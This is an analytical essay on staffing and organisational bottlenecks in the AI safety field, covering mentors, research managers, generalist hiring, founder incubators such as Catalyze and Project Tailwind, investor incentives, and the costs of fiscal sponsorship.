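These facts fit together if mentoring and employing are very different commitments. MATS pays the fellow, provides a research manager and ends the arrangement after three months. An employer takes on a salary and years of supervision, and may have to dismiss someone. MATS turned away some of the 87 mentors because of doubts about their research. But many researchers still seem to have some time for beginners when another organisation handles the administration, which suggests that part of the supervisor shortage is a shortage of managers.

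Zurek thinks research managers are especially hard to find. They help researchers plan projects, keep to deadlines and work with colleagues, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers. A good research manager might let each senior scientist supervise more people without the work getting worse. Some researchers could probably achieve more in this role than in research, though most people who enter the field through a fellowship have trained for research.

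### Generalists

Kairos and Constellation made their case for generalists while announcing a programme to train them. They counted more than 20 research fellowships but only about seven for other work. They wrote that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom zero to five meet the basic requirements. They drew on two years of running programmes, their own hiring and conversations with about 30 senior people.

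The fellowship numbers are weaker evidence of a shortage of skilled people than they seem, because training is roughly in proportion to existing jobs. Kairos and Constellation estimated that a few hundred people in the field do non-research work and a few thousand do research, or about one non-researcher for every ten researchers. They expected about 300 non-research fellows in 2026, which would be 12–15% of the number of research fellows. The stronger evidence is that employers can't fill their vacancies and the existing fieldbuilding programmes lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

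Kairos and Constellation think an organisation can hire finance, law or human resources professionals from outside the field, but that people who run programmes or find talent also need to understand the field and care about its aims. Zurek goes further, saying even a junior fieldbuilder needs wide contacts and a good grasp of strategy. Almost nobody outside the field has these, and people inside it tend to choose research because it has a visible career path and often pays better.

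Two professionals who were trying to enter the field looked into this in early 2026. They approached about 20 organisations and reported eight interviews, including one written reply and a second conversation with someone they had already interviewed. Most of the organisations worked on fieldbuilding or governance. Four respondents said they usually hired generalists through personal connections, and all but one of the others implied it.

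These employers disagreed about what to look for in applicants. Some put commitment to the mission first and thought skills or background knowledge could come later. Others put professional ability first and assumed that anyone applying at the field's salaries must care about the mission. The same applicant could therefore impress one organisation and seem unsuitable to another. The interviewers also suspected that some employers mistook unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary for a lack of commitment.

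One small research organisation said it had no serious hiring problem because it had just filled its operations post through a referral. This weakens the claim of a general shortage somewhat, but outsiders may never hear about vacancies filled this way.

Whether skilled people are scarce depends largely on how quickly outsiders can learn about AI safety. Several interviewees thought a capable senior professional needed only weeks, whereas good management judgement takes years to acquire. One organisation hired someone with no AI safety experience to deal with other institutions and said the new hire soon made it far more efficient. If this is typical, there are already plenty of suitable generalists outside the field, and employers need to get better at finding them. But one success doesn't show that it is typical, and even this small group disagreed about whether a research manager needs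 a research background.

Readers of Zurek's post questioned her claim that there were almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside AI safety. She replied to one that such people exist but employers have no obvious place to look for them. A later commenter disagreed, saying that environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in this work and tens of thousands of people doing it, many of them in networks that are easy to find on LinkedIn. If that's right, hiring a good recruiter might help sooner than starting a new fellowship.

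### The applicants' complaint and the employers' reply

The two career changers later interviewed 18 experienced professionals and seven people who led organisations or placed staff. The professionals had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government, technology and health care. Thirteen of them described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

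The applicants complained that employers in the field ask for experienced people, receive hundreds of applications and then leave posts empty for months. One went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of written tests, for a job managing a small team. At least three had left secure jobs to try to move into the field. Seven didn't think they could keep trying. Many had received little or no explanation for their rejections, so they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it badly. Several people had told one applicant with more than 20 years in public health that former government employees were too rigid for AI work.

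Most of the 18 came forward after reading the pair's first article, so people with a grievance are probably overrepresented. Some experienced outsiders do get in. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* mentions fellows ranging from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years' experience.

Applications take a lot of time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including four on the general form. If all 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 spent four hours on the form, that stage took more than 8,800 hours, or nearly five working years. Applicants can reuse some of their answers for other fellowships that ask similar questions, but most of the time is wasted.

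Employers reply that a large number of applications may include very few people they could hire. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. AI tools have made it easy to apply, and some CVs match the job description so precisely that recruiters don't believe them. One recruiter had spoken to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

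Not every employer agrees that good applicants are rare. One hiring manager regularly found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to advance immediately, compared with the zero to five that Kairos and Constellation described. The gap may exist because the jobs were different, or because some of the 20 would have failed a work trial.

Both sides could be right. There may be many capable outsiders among the hundreds of applicants, but an employer who spends between 30 seconds and five minutes on each application can't reliably identify them. A friend's recommendation is much better evidence and takes almost no effort to get. So employers can experience a shortage while rejecting capable people they don't know.

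Whether employers are right to wait depends on how much harm a bad hire does. Suppose an organisation can fill a post in two months with a 70% chance of choosing well, or in eight months with a 90% chance, and that it takes four months to discover a mistake and start again. Over two years, the quick employer would get about 19 months of good work on average, and the slow one about 15. These numbers are invented, and a single bad hire in a team of six could do damage that lasts for years. But many employers in this field think AI may transform the world soon, which should make them especially reluctant to leave a post empty for eight months.

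Organisations could at least make better use of what they learn about the people they turn down. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, compares letters from 20 organisations. Almost half recommend BlueDot, which doesn't help applicants who have already taken its courses. ML4Good, which runs training camps, has seven versions of its letter and invites overqualified applicants to teach. Programmes could also tell each other about applicants they narrowly rejected. Work on a shared database has begun, but programmes would have to trust each other's judgement and handle personal data lawfully. An experienced recruiter commented that detailed feedback takes a lot of staff time and can create legal risks.

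### Programmes for the newer gaps

Kairos and Constellation announced the Generator Residency, which ran in Berkeley from June to August 2026. It had room for 15 to 30 people, who received $6,000 a month, housing and a project budget. Residents spent the first weeks developing ideas and meeting people at Constellation. They were then meant to carry out a project, such as running a specialist conference or building a hiring system for several small organisations. Such a project gives a generalist a track record, as a paper does for a researcher.

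The residency had produced two new programmes by early November. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive helps technical people move into policy. Both address shortages that Zurek had identified. In the analysis she cites, nearly half the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' board called for information security skills, yet very few programmes trained people in those skills.

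The residency's organisers hoped that most residents who wanted a job would find one at a suitable organisation within 12 months, by August 2027. No placement figures seem to have appeared yet. If 30 people took part and just over half found jobs, that would be 16 hires, compared with 5 to 10 a year from the earlier fieldbuilding programmes.

Other organisations have started to train generalists. MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026, when it also moved from two cohorts a year to three. GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, is offering a summer 2027 track in London for people in communications, policy, operations and programme management. These programmes may lose some graduates to funders. In December 2026, Sharp wrote in *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* that funders with new AI wealth wanted to hire nonprofit staff as grantmakers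 and would pay them far more than nonprofits could.

The MATS Residency, which is for more experienced researchers, now takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months. They pursue their own research agendas on salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. In *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, Constellation describes its year-long salaried post for experienced people. Residencies like these could eventually produce supervisors, but the shortage may get worse first, because a senior researcher who leaves a team to spend two years on their own agenda isn't supervising anyone there.

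### If AI does the research

Many people now in training are learning to do work that AI systems are increasingly able to do. Organisations told Teichman in late 2025 that they expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, by which they meant the ability to choose promising questions and decide what to do next.

Some teams at AI companies already had AI agents building entire software features. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools because they noticed and corrected bad designs. Junior engineers often accepted whatever the AI produced, and somebody had to rewrite it later. AI tools therefore made experience more valuable, at least at that stage.

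This weakens the case for training more people to run experiments that someone else has designed. It could also ease the supervisor shortage, because a senior researcher who can give routine experiments to an AI system needs fewer assistants. But junior researchers normally become senior ones by running such experiments under supervision. If organisations stop hiring them, they'll have few new supervisors in five years.

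How much that matters depends on how fast AI improves. A fellow who started in 2026 might need several years to become a good supervisor. If AI can do most safety research by then, much of the training will have come too late. If progress is slower, an organisation that stopped taking beginners in 2026 will badly need the supervisors they could have become. Since nobody knows which will happen, it seems sensible to keep training researchers but spend more of the training on choosing problems and checking AI-generated work. Richard Ngo's kind of exploratory research might also suit some fellows better than a project that has to produce a paper in three months.

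One argument Kairos and Constellation make for generalists is that AI may automate safety research sooner than most other work. The argument is plausible for jobs that depend on trust and personal contact, such as persuading a government department to adopt a testing standard. It is less convincing for routine operations, because AI can also draft contracts, organise schedules and sort applications.

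The employers' forecasts may be wrong. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, MATS said it hadn't formally checked, but its impression was that the report had the direction right. A proper comparison of those predictions with the jobs that organisations went on to fill would take little effort and would help fellowships decide whom to train next.

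## The case that founders and organisations are the scarce resource

Fellowships can train people for jobs that nobody has created. Several people in AI safety think the field is mainly short of founders, though their reasons have changed. In 2023 the concern was that existing groups couldn't hire all the good candidates. By late 2025 it was that a lot of important work had no organisation doing it. Almost any competent new group helps with the first problem by creating jobs, but the second requires groups that do the missing work. Another lab that tests AI models, for example, doesn't help a country that has no AI policy advisers.

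### From missing jobs to missing projects

Marius Hobbhahn argued in September 2023, soon after he started Apollo Research, that the field had too few jobs for its capable people. He thought Apollo's applicants alone could fill a handful of new organisations. His best guess was that the field had between two and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure covered people who could contribute within a month of starting work, while the high figure included those who would need up to half a year and decent mentorship. He admitted that he had no solid method for this, but he had watched MATS, Anthropic, Redwood and others turn strong people away.

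He suggested that funders give groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year's work, or at most $1.5m per group. The groups wouldn't need a brilliant research agenda, because they could replicate or extend other people's work while they learned to lead research. Even if more than half of the groups failed, he thought little would be lost, since most of their members would otherwise have had no job in AI safety.

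In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, blamed the field's culture for how few people start organisations. Founders get less respect than researchers and often less pay. People who worry about AI also tend to be sceptical and cautious, which he thought made them poorly suited to courting investors or releasing a first product quickly. He added that grantmakers had made things worse by holding back young organisations that wanted to grow.

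Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. He wrote that the number of people applying to be MATS mentors was growing by half each year, while the number of researchers at work was growing by only a quarter. Over eight years, that slower rate gives:

1.25⁸ ≈ 6

Tenfold growth over eight years would take about 33% a year, and hundredfold growth about 78%. Hobbhahn had wanted faster growth, about tenfold every two years, but on McAleese's estimates the number of technical staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025. A shortage of founders could explain the slower growth, but so could a shortage of money or supervisors. Kidd described his post as a lot of hot takes and pointed out that he is a founder himself.

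lukeprog's advertisement for recruiters, which closed in December 2025, described a different problem. Coefficient had funded dozens of AI safety projects over ten years, but he thought most of the activities that would help still had no significant project behind them, mainly because funders received so few promising applications.

Coefficient Giving has since said that many people could do more good by starting their own projects, especially staff at the leading AI companies. Hobbhahn's argument that little is lost when a start-up fails may hold for a rejected applicant who joins one, but it doesn't apply to those staff. A senior safety researcher who leaves Google DeepMind to found a start-up gives up work that was probably useful.

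### The organisations that funders want

In late 2025 lukeprog wanted policy advisers in important countries that get little attention, better specifications of how AI models should behave, and a sturdier system for reporting AI incidents. He also wanted software to detect and block the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tools to check whether countries comply with an AI treaty, and better ways for companies and governments to calm a crisis. In May 2026 he added a credible scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of the reasoning models write out before answering, and more specialised auditors.

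The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that also campaigns on AI, already publishes a scorecard of AI companies twice a year. Seven researchers and governance experts assessed nine companies for the July 2026 edition, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. They used public data and information the companies supplied to grade six categories, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic came top with a C+, and no company got an A in any category.

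lukeprog didn't explain what he thought the existing scorecards lacked, but this one has some obvious weaknesses. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, so the experts probably knew less about nearly half the companies. Mistral, which came last, said the framework didn't suit its approach to developing models, which anyone can download and modify. A more credible scorecard would need criteria that such a company couldn't easily dismiss. It would also need evidence of what companies do, as well as what they write about themselves. Analysts can get some of this from outside by testing released models or interviewing former staff, but the rest takes an auditor.

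If a company claims that its safeguards stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, an outside tester can try to bypass them in the public product. An auditor with full access could also test the model with its safeguards switched off, read the company's internal results and check that staff follow the published procedures. Such an audit needs experts in biology, security and machine learning, and the company has to give them access.

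Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes AVERI as a nonprofit that promotes external auditing, so it alone doesn't meet lukeprog's request for more auditors. Brundage and more than 30 other experts proposed four levels of assurance. Level 1 is roughly today's practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, and Level 4 would be reliable enough to support a treaty between countries.

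AVERI had raised $7.5m at its launch and wanted $13m to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage expects insurers and large customers to demand audits even if governments don't. The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's funders, has an interest in that demand. AVERI has also taken donations from employees of leading AI companies. These donors know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in the companies that AVERI wants audited.

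### How an incubator works

An incubator, unlike an active grantmaker, starts with promising people and helps them turn a plan into an organisation. Catalyze Impact described its method in detail in 2023, when it asked for money on Manifund for a pilot.

Catalyze planned to take up to 20 people for three months. It hoped for at least eight researchers or engineers who understood AI safety and eight entrepreneurs with around two years' experience managing projects. Its staff would choose the most promising research proposals and show them to a panel of experts with diverse opinions. The panel would ask whether each proposal had a clear path to impact and could grow.

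For the first month, participants would attend online lectures on subjects such as fundraising and hiring, and do assignments together, partly to find out whom they could work with. They would then spend two months in London, choosing co-founders and starting to build their organisations with help from mentors. Near the end, they would pitch to a group of funders willing to provide a small first sum.

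An incubator's introductions may help founders as much as its teaching. Kidd says he would probably have struggled to expand MATS without the contacts he made at a workshop Lightcone Infrastructure held in the winter of 2021–22. Founders who already have such contacts may get much less from an incubator.

The full programme would have cost $635,000, including $149,000 for housing and $146,000 for stipends of about $2,400 a month. Catalyze wanted to attract senior people who couldn't risk independent research because they had a mortgage and a family, but $2,400 a month wouldn't cover much of a family's expenses. Catalyze acknowledged that the stipend was low.

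### The Catalyze pilot

Catalyze had hoped to start in early 2024, but by that spring it had raised only about $130,000. About 130 people had expressed interest. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 with 11 organisations. Three were companies, and the other eight were nonprofits or leaning towards becoming nonprofits.

Catalyze Impact published a profile of each. TamperSec was developing a secure box for existing AI servers that detects tiny alterations to the hardware and deletes a secret key if someone tampers with it. Governments could use this to check compliance with a treaty, one of the gaps lukeprog lists. More Light protected people who report wrongdoing at AI companies. Netholabs was recording the brain activity of mice as a step towards emulating whole brains, which does not resemble anything on lukeprog's lists. Lyra Research and a company still in stealth both wanted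 to automate AI safety research.

Catalyze published its targets before the pilot, which few support organisations do. The results in the table come from Catalyze and its participants, except for the founder counts, which come from the 11 profiles.

| Target | Early result |
|---|---|
| At least 8 researchers and 8 entrepreneurs | 16 founders listed |
| At least 30% of organisations raise over $1m each within a year | Three selected organisations had raised about $315,000 between them |
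| At least three in five participants still work with a co-founder from the programme four months later | 7 of the 11 organisations listed only one founder |
| Over 80% would recommend the programme | 85% rated the time they spent on it as at least three times as valuable as the alternative |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading conferences | Too early to tell |

The $1m target was badly matched to what the organisations were seeking. Four of the 11 would have had to raise that much to reach 30%. Only TamperSec said it was looking for more than $1m, though Netholabs gave no figure. The other nine wanted $700,000 or less for their immediate plans, so they could have raised the full amount and still missed the target.

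Catalyze published its results only a few months after the pilot, so they don't show whether it met the one-year target. Luthien, which is turning research on controlling untrustworthy AI into practical tools, had raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's seed funders. Coordinal Research had raised $110,000. Wiser Human, which models how AI agents could cause harm, had received $15,000 of the $400,000 it wanted. Kidd later listed TamperSec among the AI security start-ups with venture capital, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another start-up programme had also supported it, so that funding can't be credited to Catalyze alone.

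Participants estimated that the programme had saved them about 11 months on average. They could hardly know how long they would have taken without it, and people who have just received free teaching and introductions are likely to overestimate the benefit.

Some plans changed quickly. Cecilia Callas had intended to run a fellowship for employees of AI companies, but within a few months she had seed money for a communications project. The founders of Lyra and the stealth company, Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau, teamed up as Coordinal. Mehta had first paired with someone else during the programme, but they separated in January.

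Kidd had given Catalyze $15,000 as a Manifund regrantor before the pilot. He worried that the team had little experience of growing organisations, and that there might not be enough senior research talent for many viable new organisations. He recommended a small trial to find out. He disclosed that he was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze and that he expected many MATS alumni to take part.

### Other routes for founders

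Founders can now choose from several other programmes, but a team may be too early or too established for some of them. In the table, "pre-seed" means the founders are still testing a plan or building a first product.

| Programme | Whom it suits | What it offers | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's Incubator Week | People with an idea, including graduates of its courses | Five days, then possibly up to $200,000 | None specified |
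| Seldon Lab | Pre-seed companies working on AI safety and assurance | 12 weeks in San Francisco | Company |
| Halcyon Futures | Founders of new organisations | Nonprofit grants of up to $3m, or investment | Nonprofit or company |
| Project Tailwind, pre-seed | Individuals or teams developing a plan | $200,000 to $2m over 9–18 months | No legal entity needed yet |
| Project Tailwind, seed | Teams ready to launch | $2m to $20m over 18–36 months | Own legal entity or fiscal sponsor |
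| Project Tailwind, scale | Exceptional new teams or proven organisations | $20m to over $200m | Nonprofit preferred |

Halcyon seems to have the strongest record. Kidd credits it with helping to launch seven organisations, including AVERI, Transluce and Goodfire. But helping to launch an organisation can mean anything from recruiting its founder to providing part of its funding, and the list leaves out any that failed. A commenter on Kidd's post was much more pessimistic about these organisations and offered to bet on how they would look in five years, as judged by a small panel of trusted people.

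In 2026, Manifund and the shared office Mox started Surplus, an incubator for software companies. They say they raised $1.5m for its first group, which was due to begin in San Francisco in late July. Manifund argues that nonprofits with new AI money will want to buy services, so someone should build companies that provide those services.

Project Tailwind is much larger. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* argues that aviation has incident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar. Coefficient wants "philanthropic founders" to build what markets won't, and it is using talent scouts and paying for successful referrals to find them. The comparison is limited, though, because aviation regulators have the legal power to ground an aeroplane, which a nonprofit can't give itself.

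Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* shows how Tailwind differs from a small start-up grant. Founders can pay competitive salaries, and if a project goes well they can ask for seed money after three months instead of waiting for the first grant to run out. Coefficient will consider ideas outside its own list. It automatically filters out proposals that seem to be AI-generated and doesn't expect to answer everyone. Tailwind opened only in September 2026, so it had little time to produce organisations by the end of the year.

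### Whether to join an organisation or start one

Every new organisation needs a leader, and in AI safety that person is often a senior researcher who could otherwise supervise others. Five groups of four need five directors and five sets of accounts, while one group of 20 needs one of each. Because supervisors are already scarce, splitting the field this way could reduce how much research it produces.

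Hobbhahn answered that many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good colleagues and plenty of computing power but little reason to take on newcomers. He knew lots of people with no experience of leading research who he thought could run a team of three to ten. They would make mistakes, but a new organisation would give them a chance to learn. He may well be right about people with management experience elsewhere. He was also confident that operations staff were easy to find, but Kairos and Constellation reported the opposite in 2026.

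The commenter who was pessimistic about Halcyon's organisations also wanted more people to found organisations, but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. The commenter argued that if the goal were only to enlarge the field, people could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR.AI, all of which could absorb many people. The commenter worried more that founders in AI safety can't rely on customers to tell them when they're wrong. Founders therefore need a good strategic understanding of the problem, and the commenter wanted them to demonstrate it by writing publicly or spending a long time with a mentor who has done so.

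Kidd agreed that founders should test their ideas on other people, but didn't think they had to publish research or post on forums to do so. He also thought a great founder would do more for the field by starting a research group or training programme than by joining a large one. Neither Kidd nor the commenter had much evidence beyond examples. The commenter's central examples of what AI safety founders had produced were OpenAI and Anthropic, while Kidd named Redwood, METR, GovAI and others.

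Coefficient advises Tailwind applicants to talk to anyone already working on the problem before starting something new, because an existing group may have expertise, relationships or a reputation that a new one would take years to build. It will also consider funding a new team inside an existing group. A new method for testing models might fit well inside METR, for example, but a scorecard rating AI companies probably needs a separate organisation, since readers would be suspicious of ratings from a group that depends on those companies for access.

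### Money from investors

Founders of companies can also raise money from investors. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, now a $300bn industry. Companies could build on the internet because customers and regulators trusted their systems to be secure. If businesses will pay for trustworthy AI as they do for cybersecurity, founders can build large safety companies without waiting for grants.

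However, customers mostly pay to protect themselves. A bank will buy software that stops its AI agent from leaking account details, but it has much less reason to fund research on whether future models will deceive their developers. Mehta encountered this problem in late 2025, when Coordinal joined the 50/50 start-up accelerator. He wrote that most of the safety companies that investors would back sold security software, and that founders who wanted strong funding had to give up much of their original mission.

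Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio, agrees that safety start-ups may optimise for what appeals to investors instead of doing the most useful work. He hopes that investors who care about AI safety will think further ahead than most, and says the few early ones do. That might hold for a first investment, but a growing company will usually need more money later from people who care less about safety.

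Investors may also want founders to take more risk than is good for AI safety. If a fund backs 20 companies and each independently has a 5% chance of a huge success, the fund has a 64% chance of at least one such success, while each founder still has only 5%. The fund also can't lose more than it invested, but a safety company could cause wider harm if its tools speed up dangerous AI development.

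Kidd's critic expected many young founders to end up selling training environments, which are simulated tasks that AI companies use to improve their models. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of the AI safety field, Mechanize and Calaveras, while he counted about 150 organisations as promoting safety. The critic replied that selling environments had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within a year or two.

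Coefficient's partial solution is to fund companies only if they are public-benefit corporations, whose charters include a public purpose alongside profit. This gives directors some freedom to turn down lucrative work that would harm the mission, but doesn't require them to. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, and many people in AI safety still think it is making the problem worse.

### Why Coordinal closed

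In May 2026 Mehta published a postmortem of Coordinal. He and Thibodeau had wanted to build a system that could take a short instruction, such as to repeat a paper's experiment with one change, then write the code, run the experiment and report the results. They hoped it would help safety research keep pace with AI development.

They spent most of the first half of 2025 building demonstrations and applying for grants, but won none. In April a contact at a shared office reintroduced Mehta to a funder who had rejected his pitch at Catalyze, and this time the funder agreed. Coordinal raised $125,000 in return for future shares, slightly more than Catalyze had reported. Catalyze had described Coordinal as a nonprofit, but Mehta set it up as a company, partly because he was frustrated with how long grants took.

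More than half of that money would go on computing and contractors, and Mehta estimated the rest would pay two Bay Area salaries for no more than six months. He and Thibodeau parted in October. He found another co-founder in November, but that partnership ended in late January.

He then made a last attempt on his own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, his system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000. But a friend who tried the product couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient had shown interest and asked for a budget, so he requested $1m for a year. In April it turned him down because he didn't have enough research experience. By then he was exhausted and had mostly moved on.

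Mehta blames himself for much of this. He tried to do three jobs at once, waited too long to show anyone his work and ignored his doubts about co-founders. But he also thinks an outside group was always likely to fall behind on this work, because AI companies kept building the same tools faster. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made one of his early systems redundant. A better incubator might have helped him find the right co-founder sooner, but it couldn't have prevented that competition.

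He also suspects that small grants can do harm by keeping founders going without giving them enough to finish the work. Project Tailwind's smallest grant is larger than Coordinal's whole investment and would pay for a fairer test. Tailwind might not have helped Mehta, though, because Coefficient had rejected him only five months before it opened.

People who favour new organisations expect some of them to fail, and one closure is weak evidence against incubators. Mehta gained a lot of technical experience and remained on good terms with both co-founders. He had earlier told Catalyze that he couldn't imagine Coordinal existing without the incubator's programme. If he was right, Coordinal existed because of the incubator, though Mehta paid for much of the work out of his savings.

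Mehta's case fits less well with Hobbhahn's argument that failure does little damage because people can move to another safety organisation. Mehta applied to METR but didn't pass the work trial, so he took contract work. He is now pessimistic about starting organisations given current funding. He had also had to learn how to incorporate a company, run a payroll, file state and federal taxes and draw up legal agreements for two separations.

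## Legal, financial and office services shared between organisations

Mehta's company never had more than two founders, but it still needed all this paperwork. People who favour shared services think such work takes too much of a small team's time. A group of three needs accounts, tax filings, contracts and sometimes visas, much as a group of 30 does. It doesn't have enough work for a full-time accountant, but a provider that serves 20 groups does.

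*How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide for effective altruist groups, describes an organisation that needs 2,000 hours of operations work a year, about one full-time job, split evenly between compliance, finance, human resources and recruiting. Few people are good at all four, so the guide recommends buying 500 hours from a specialist in each. It suggests that specialists might finish in 5–15% less time, but calls this range speculative. A specialist who takes 15% less time but charges 30% more per hour would cost about 10% more overall (0.85 × 1.30 ≈ 1.10). An employee of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that sells these services, wrote the guide.

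### Evidence of lost time

Nobody seems to have measured how many hours AI safety teams lose to administration. The closest evidence comes from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that has helped university research groups since 2017. BERI buys them equipment and software, hires experts and gives them access to an Uber account. Open Philanthropy recommended $70,000 for BERI's 2024 cohort, to pay for help that would be difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels.

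In January 2022 BERI sent a survey to 58 people it worked with at universities, and 28 replied. On average, they said that 35% of the projects BERI had supported would not have happened without its help, and that another 54% would have happened more slowly or taken more of their time or effort. That leaves about 11% for which BERI made little difference.

These are large effects, but BERI mostly asked people it had helped recently, and just over half of those it asked didn't answer. The averages also count each person equally, however many projects they had, and a "project" could be anything from a new research centre to a workshop.

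The respondents also worked at universities, which already have accountants and personnel departments. The survey is therefore better evidence that slow administration delays research than that small teams suffer from having none. If a shared provider grows large and cautious enough, its clients may start looking for outside help of the kind BERI provides.

### How fiscal sponsorship works

Many American donors can't easily fund a project that has no charity of its own. According to Ashgro's *FAQs*, donor-advised funds and private foundations most commonly require recipients to be public charities. Ashgro is a charity that sponsors AI safety projects, usually under an arrangement called Model A, or comprehensive sponsorship.

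When researchers with a grant sign a Model A fiscal sponsorship agreement, their project legally becomes part of the sponsor. The funder pays the sponsor, which holds the money, deducts its fee and pays the project's bills. NYLPI's legal guide for nonprofits, *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), explains that donors can ask the sponsor to spend their money on the project but can't order it to. The sponsor has to keep real control of the money, because otherwise it would only be passing gifts to a group that isn't a charity.

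A fiscal sponsor also employs the project's staff. Ashgro, for example, hires the project's leader, and a sponsor may apply for work visas for staff who need them. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis, a research nonprofit that also sponsors outside teams, offers to handle payroll, contracts, bookkeeping and tax filings. The team still does the research, raises the money, and recruits and manages its own people.

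If someone sues the project, the sponsor is liable. Superbloom's *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), which sets out a design nonprofit's terms, adds that the sponsor owns any intellectual property the project creates unless a written agreement says otherwise. A group that builds software for testing AI models would want to settle ownership before signing.

To leave its sponsor, the project must either set up its own charity or find another sponsor. The old sponsor then has to transfer the remaining money, contracts and intellectual property, and the new employer has to rehire the staff and sort out any visas. *How to accelerate your new EA organization* advises planning this well in advance. The new entity may need months to get its tax status, and the staff need an employer throughout.

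Under a looser arrangement, Model C, the project remains a separate legal entity. The sponsor receives donations meant for the project and passes them on as grants. The project employs its own staff, so the arrangement saves it much less administrative work.

### Providers and their fees

Ashgro thinks its service suits an independent researcher with a grant, or a new policy group of about five people. It works with projects in most countries and gives their leaders a portal that shows their remaining funds. Its homepage, *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety*, includes a testimonial from a coordinator of the website AI Safety Info, who credits Ashgro with helping to work out how to pay a global team. Ashgro chose the testimonial, but paying people in several countries is a good example of a job that a small team would rather not have to learn.

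BERI helps university groups and also sponsors projects. A copy of its homepage from April 2026 lists more than $33m in programme spending since 2017. BERI says in one place that it has supported over 150 groups and projects, and in another that it has supported over 115, so one of the counts is probably out of date.

Manifund's arrangement is closer to Model C. Its *Grant Agreement* is a contract between the recipient and Manifold for Charity, Manifund's legal name, and restricts the money to a stated project. This lets a donor support people who have no charity of their own. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that someone giving from a donor-advised fund would otherwise have to wait for the recipient to find a sponsor.

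Other providers differ mainly in how long they expect to host a project. SparkWell, run by the nonprofit Anti Entropy, hosts projects temporarily while they test their ideas, before they become independent. Impact Ops helps groups that already have a legal entity or have decided to create one, according to *Announcing SparkWell*.

The table also includes two sponsors from outside AI safety, Tides Center and Educopia.

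| Sponsor | Fee | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | Usually 5–10% of revenue | None stated |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $100,000 a year |
| Manifund | 5%, requested from large donors in 2025 | None stated |
| Tides Center | 9% of revenue | None stated |
| Educopia, Model A | 15% of revenue for projects joining after June 2026 | $150,000 a year |
| Educopia, Model C | 10% of revenue for projects joining after June 2026 | $150,000 a year |

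Some funders limit how much a project can spend on overheads. According to Manifund, the Foresight Institute, which funds AI research and runs hubs for it, capped overheads at 10% in a funding call that closed on 31 October 2026. If Foresight counts a sponsor's fee as an overhead, a 10% fee would use the whole allowance.

### The cost of a $500,000 project

This example compares the cost of using a sponsor with that of setting up a separate charity. All the costs are invented, apart from the range of fees. The four researchers spend $500,000 a year, and a full-time operations worker costs $100,000 a year. If they set up their own charity, they need a half-time operations worker, at $50,000 a year, and another $20,000 a year for accounts, payroll, insurance and filings. Setting it up costs $10,000 once. With a sponsor, they still need someone one day a week to help with recruitment and events,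 at $20,000 a year.

| Yearly cost | Own charity | Sponsor at 5% | Sponsor at 7% | Sponsor at 10% | Sponsor at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's fee | $0 | $25,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 | $75,000 |
| Accounts, payroll, insurance and filings | $20,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Operations help | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $70,000 | $45,000 | $55,000 | $70,000 | $95,000 |

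Their own charity costs $80,000 in the first year, slightly more than a sponsor charging 10%. After that the two cost the same. A sponsor charging 7% saves them $15,000 a year, which is useful but not enough to hire another researcher.

The fee rises with the budget, while much of the cost of running a charity doesn't. If the other costs stay as they are, the two options cost the same when:

fee rate × budget = $50,000

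That gives a budget of about $714,000 at 7% and $1m at 5%. The true figures are probably higher, because a larger charity needs more administration too. In a guide on the City of Chicago's website, T4CI likewise says sponsorship is generally more cost-effective for small budgets and advises larger projects to compare the alternatives.

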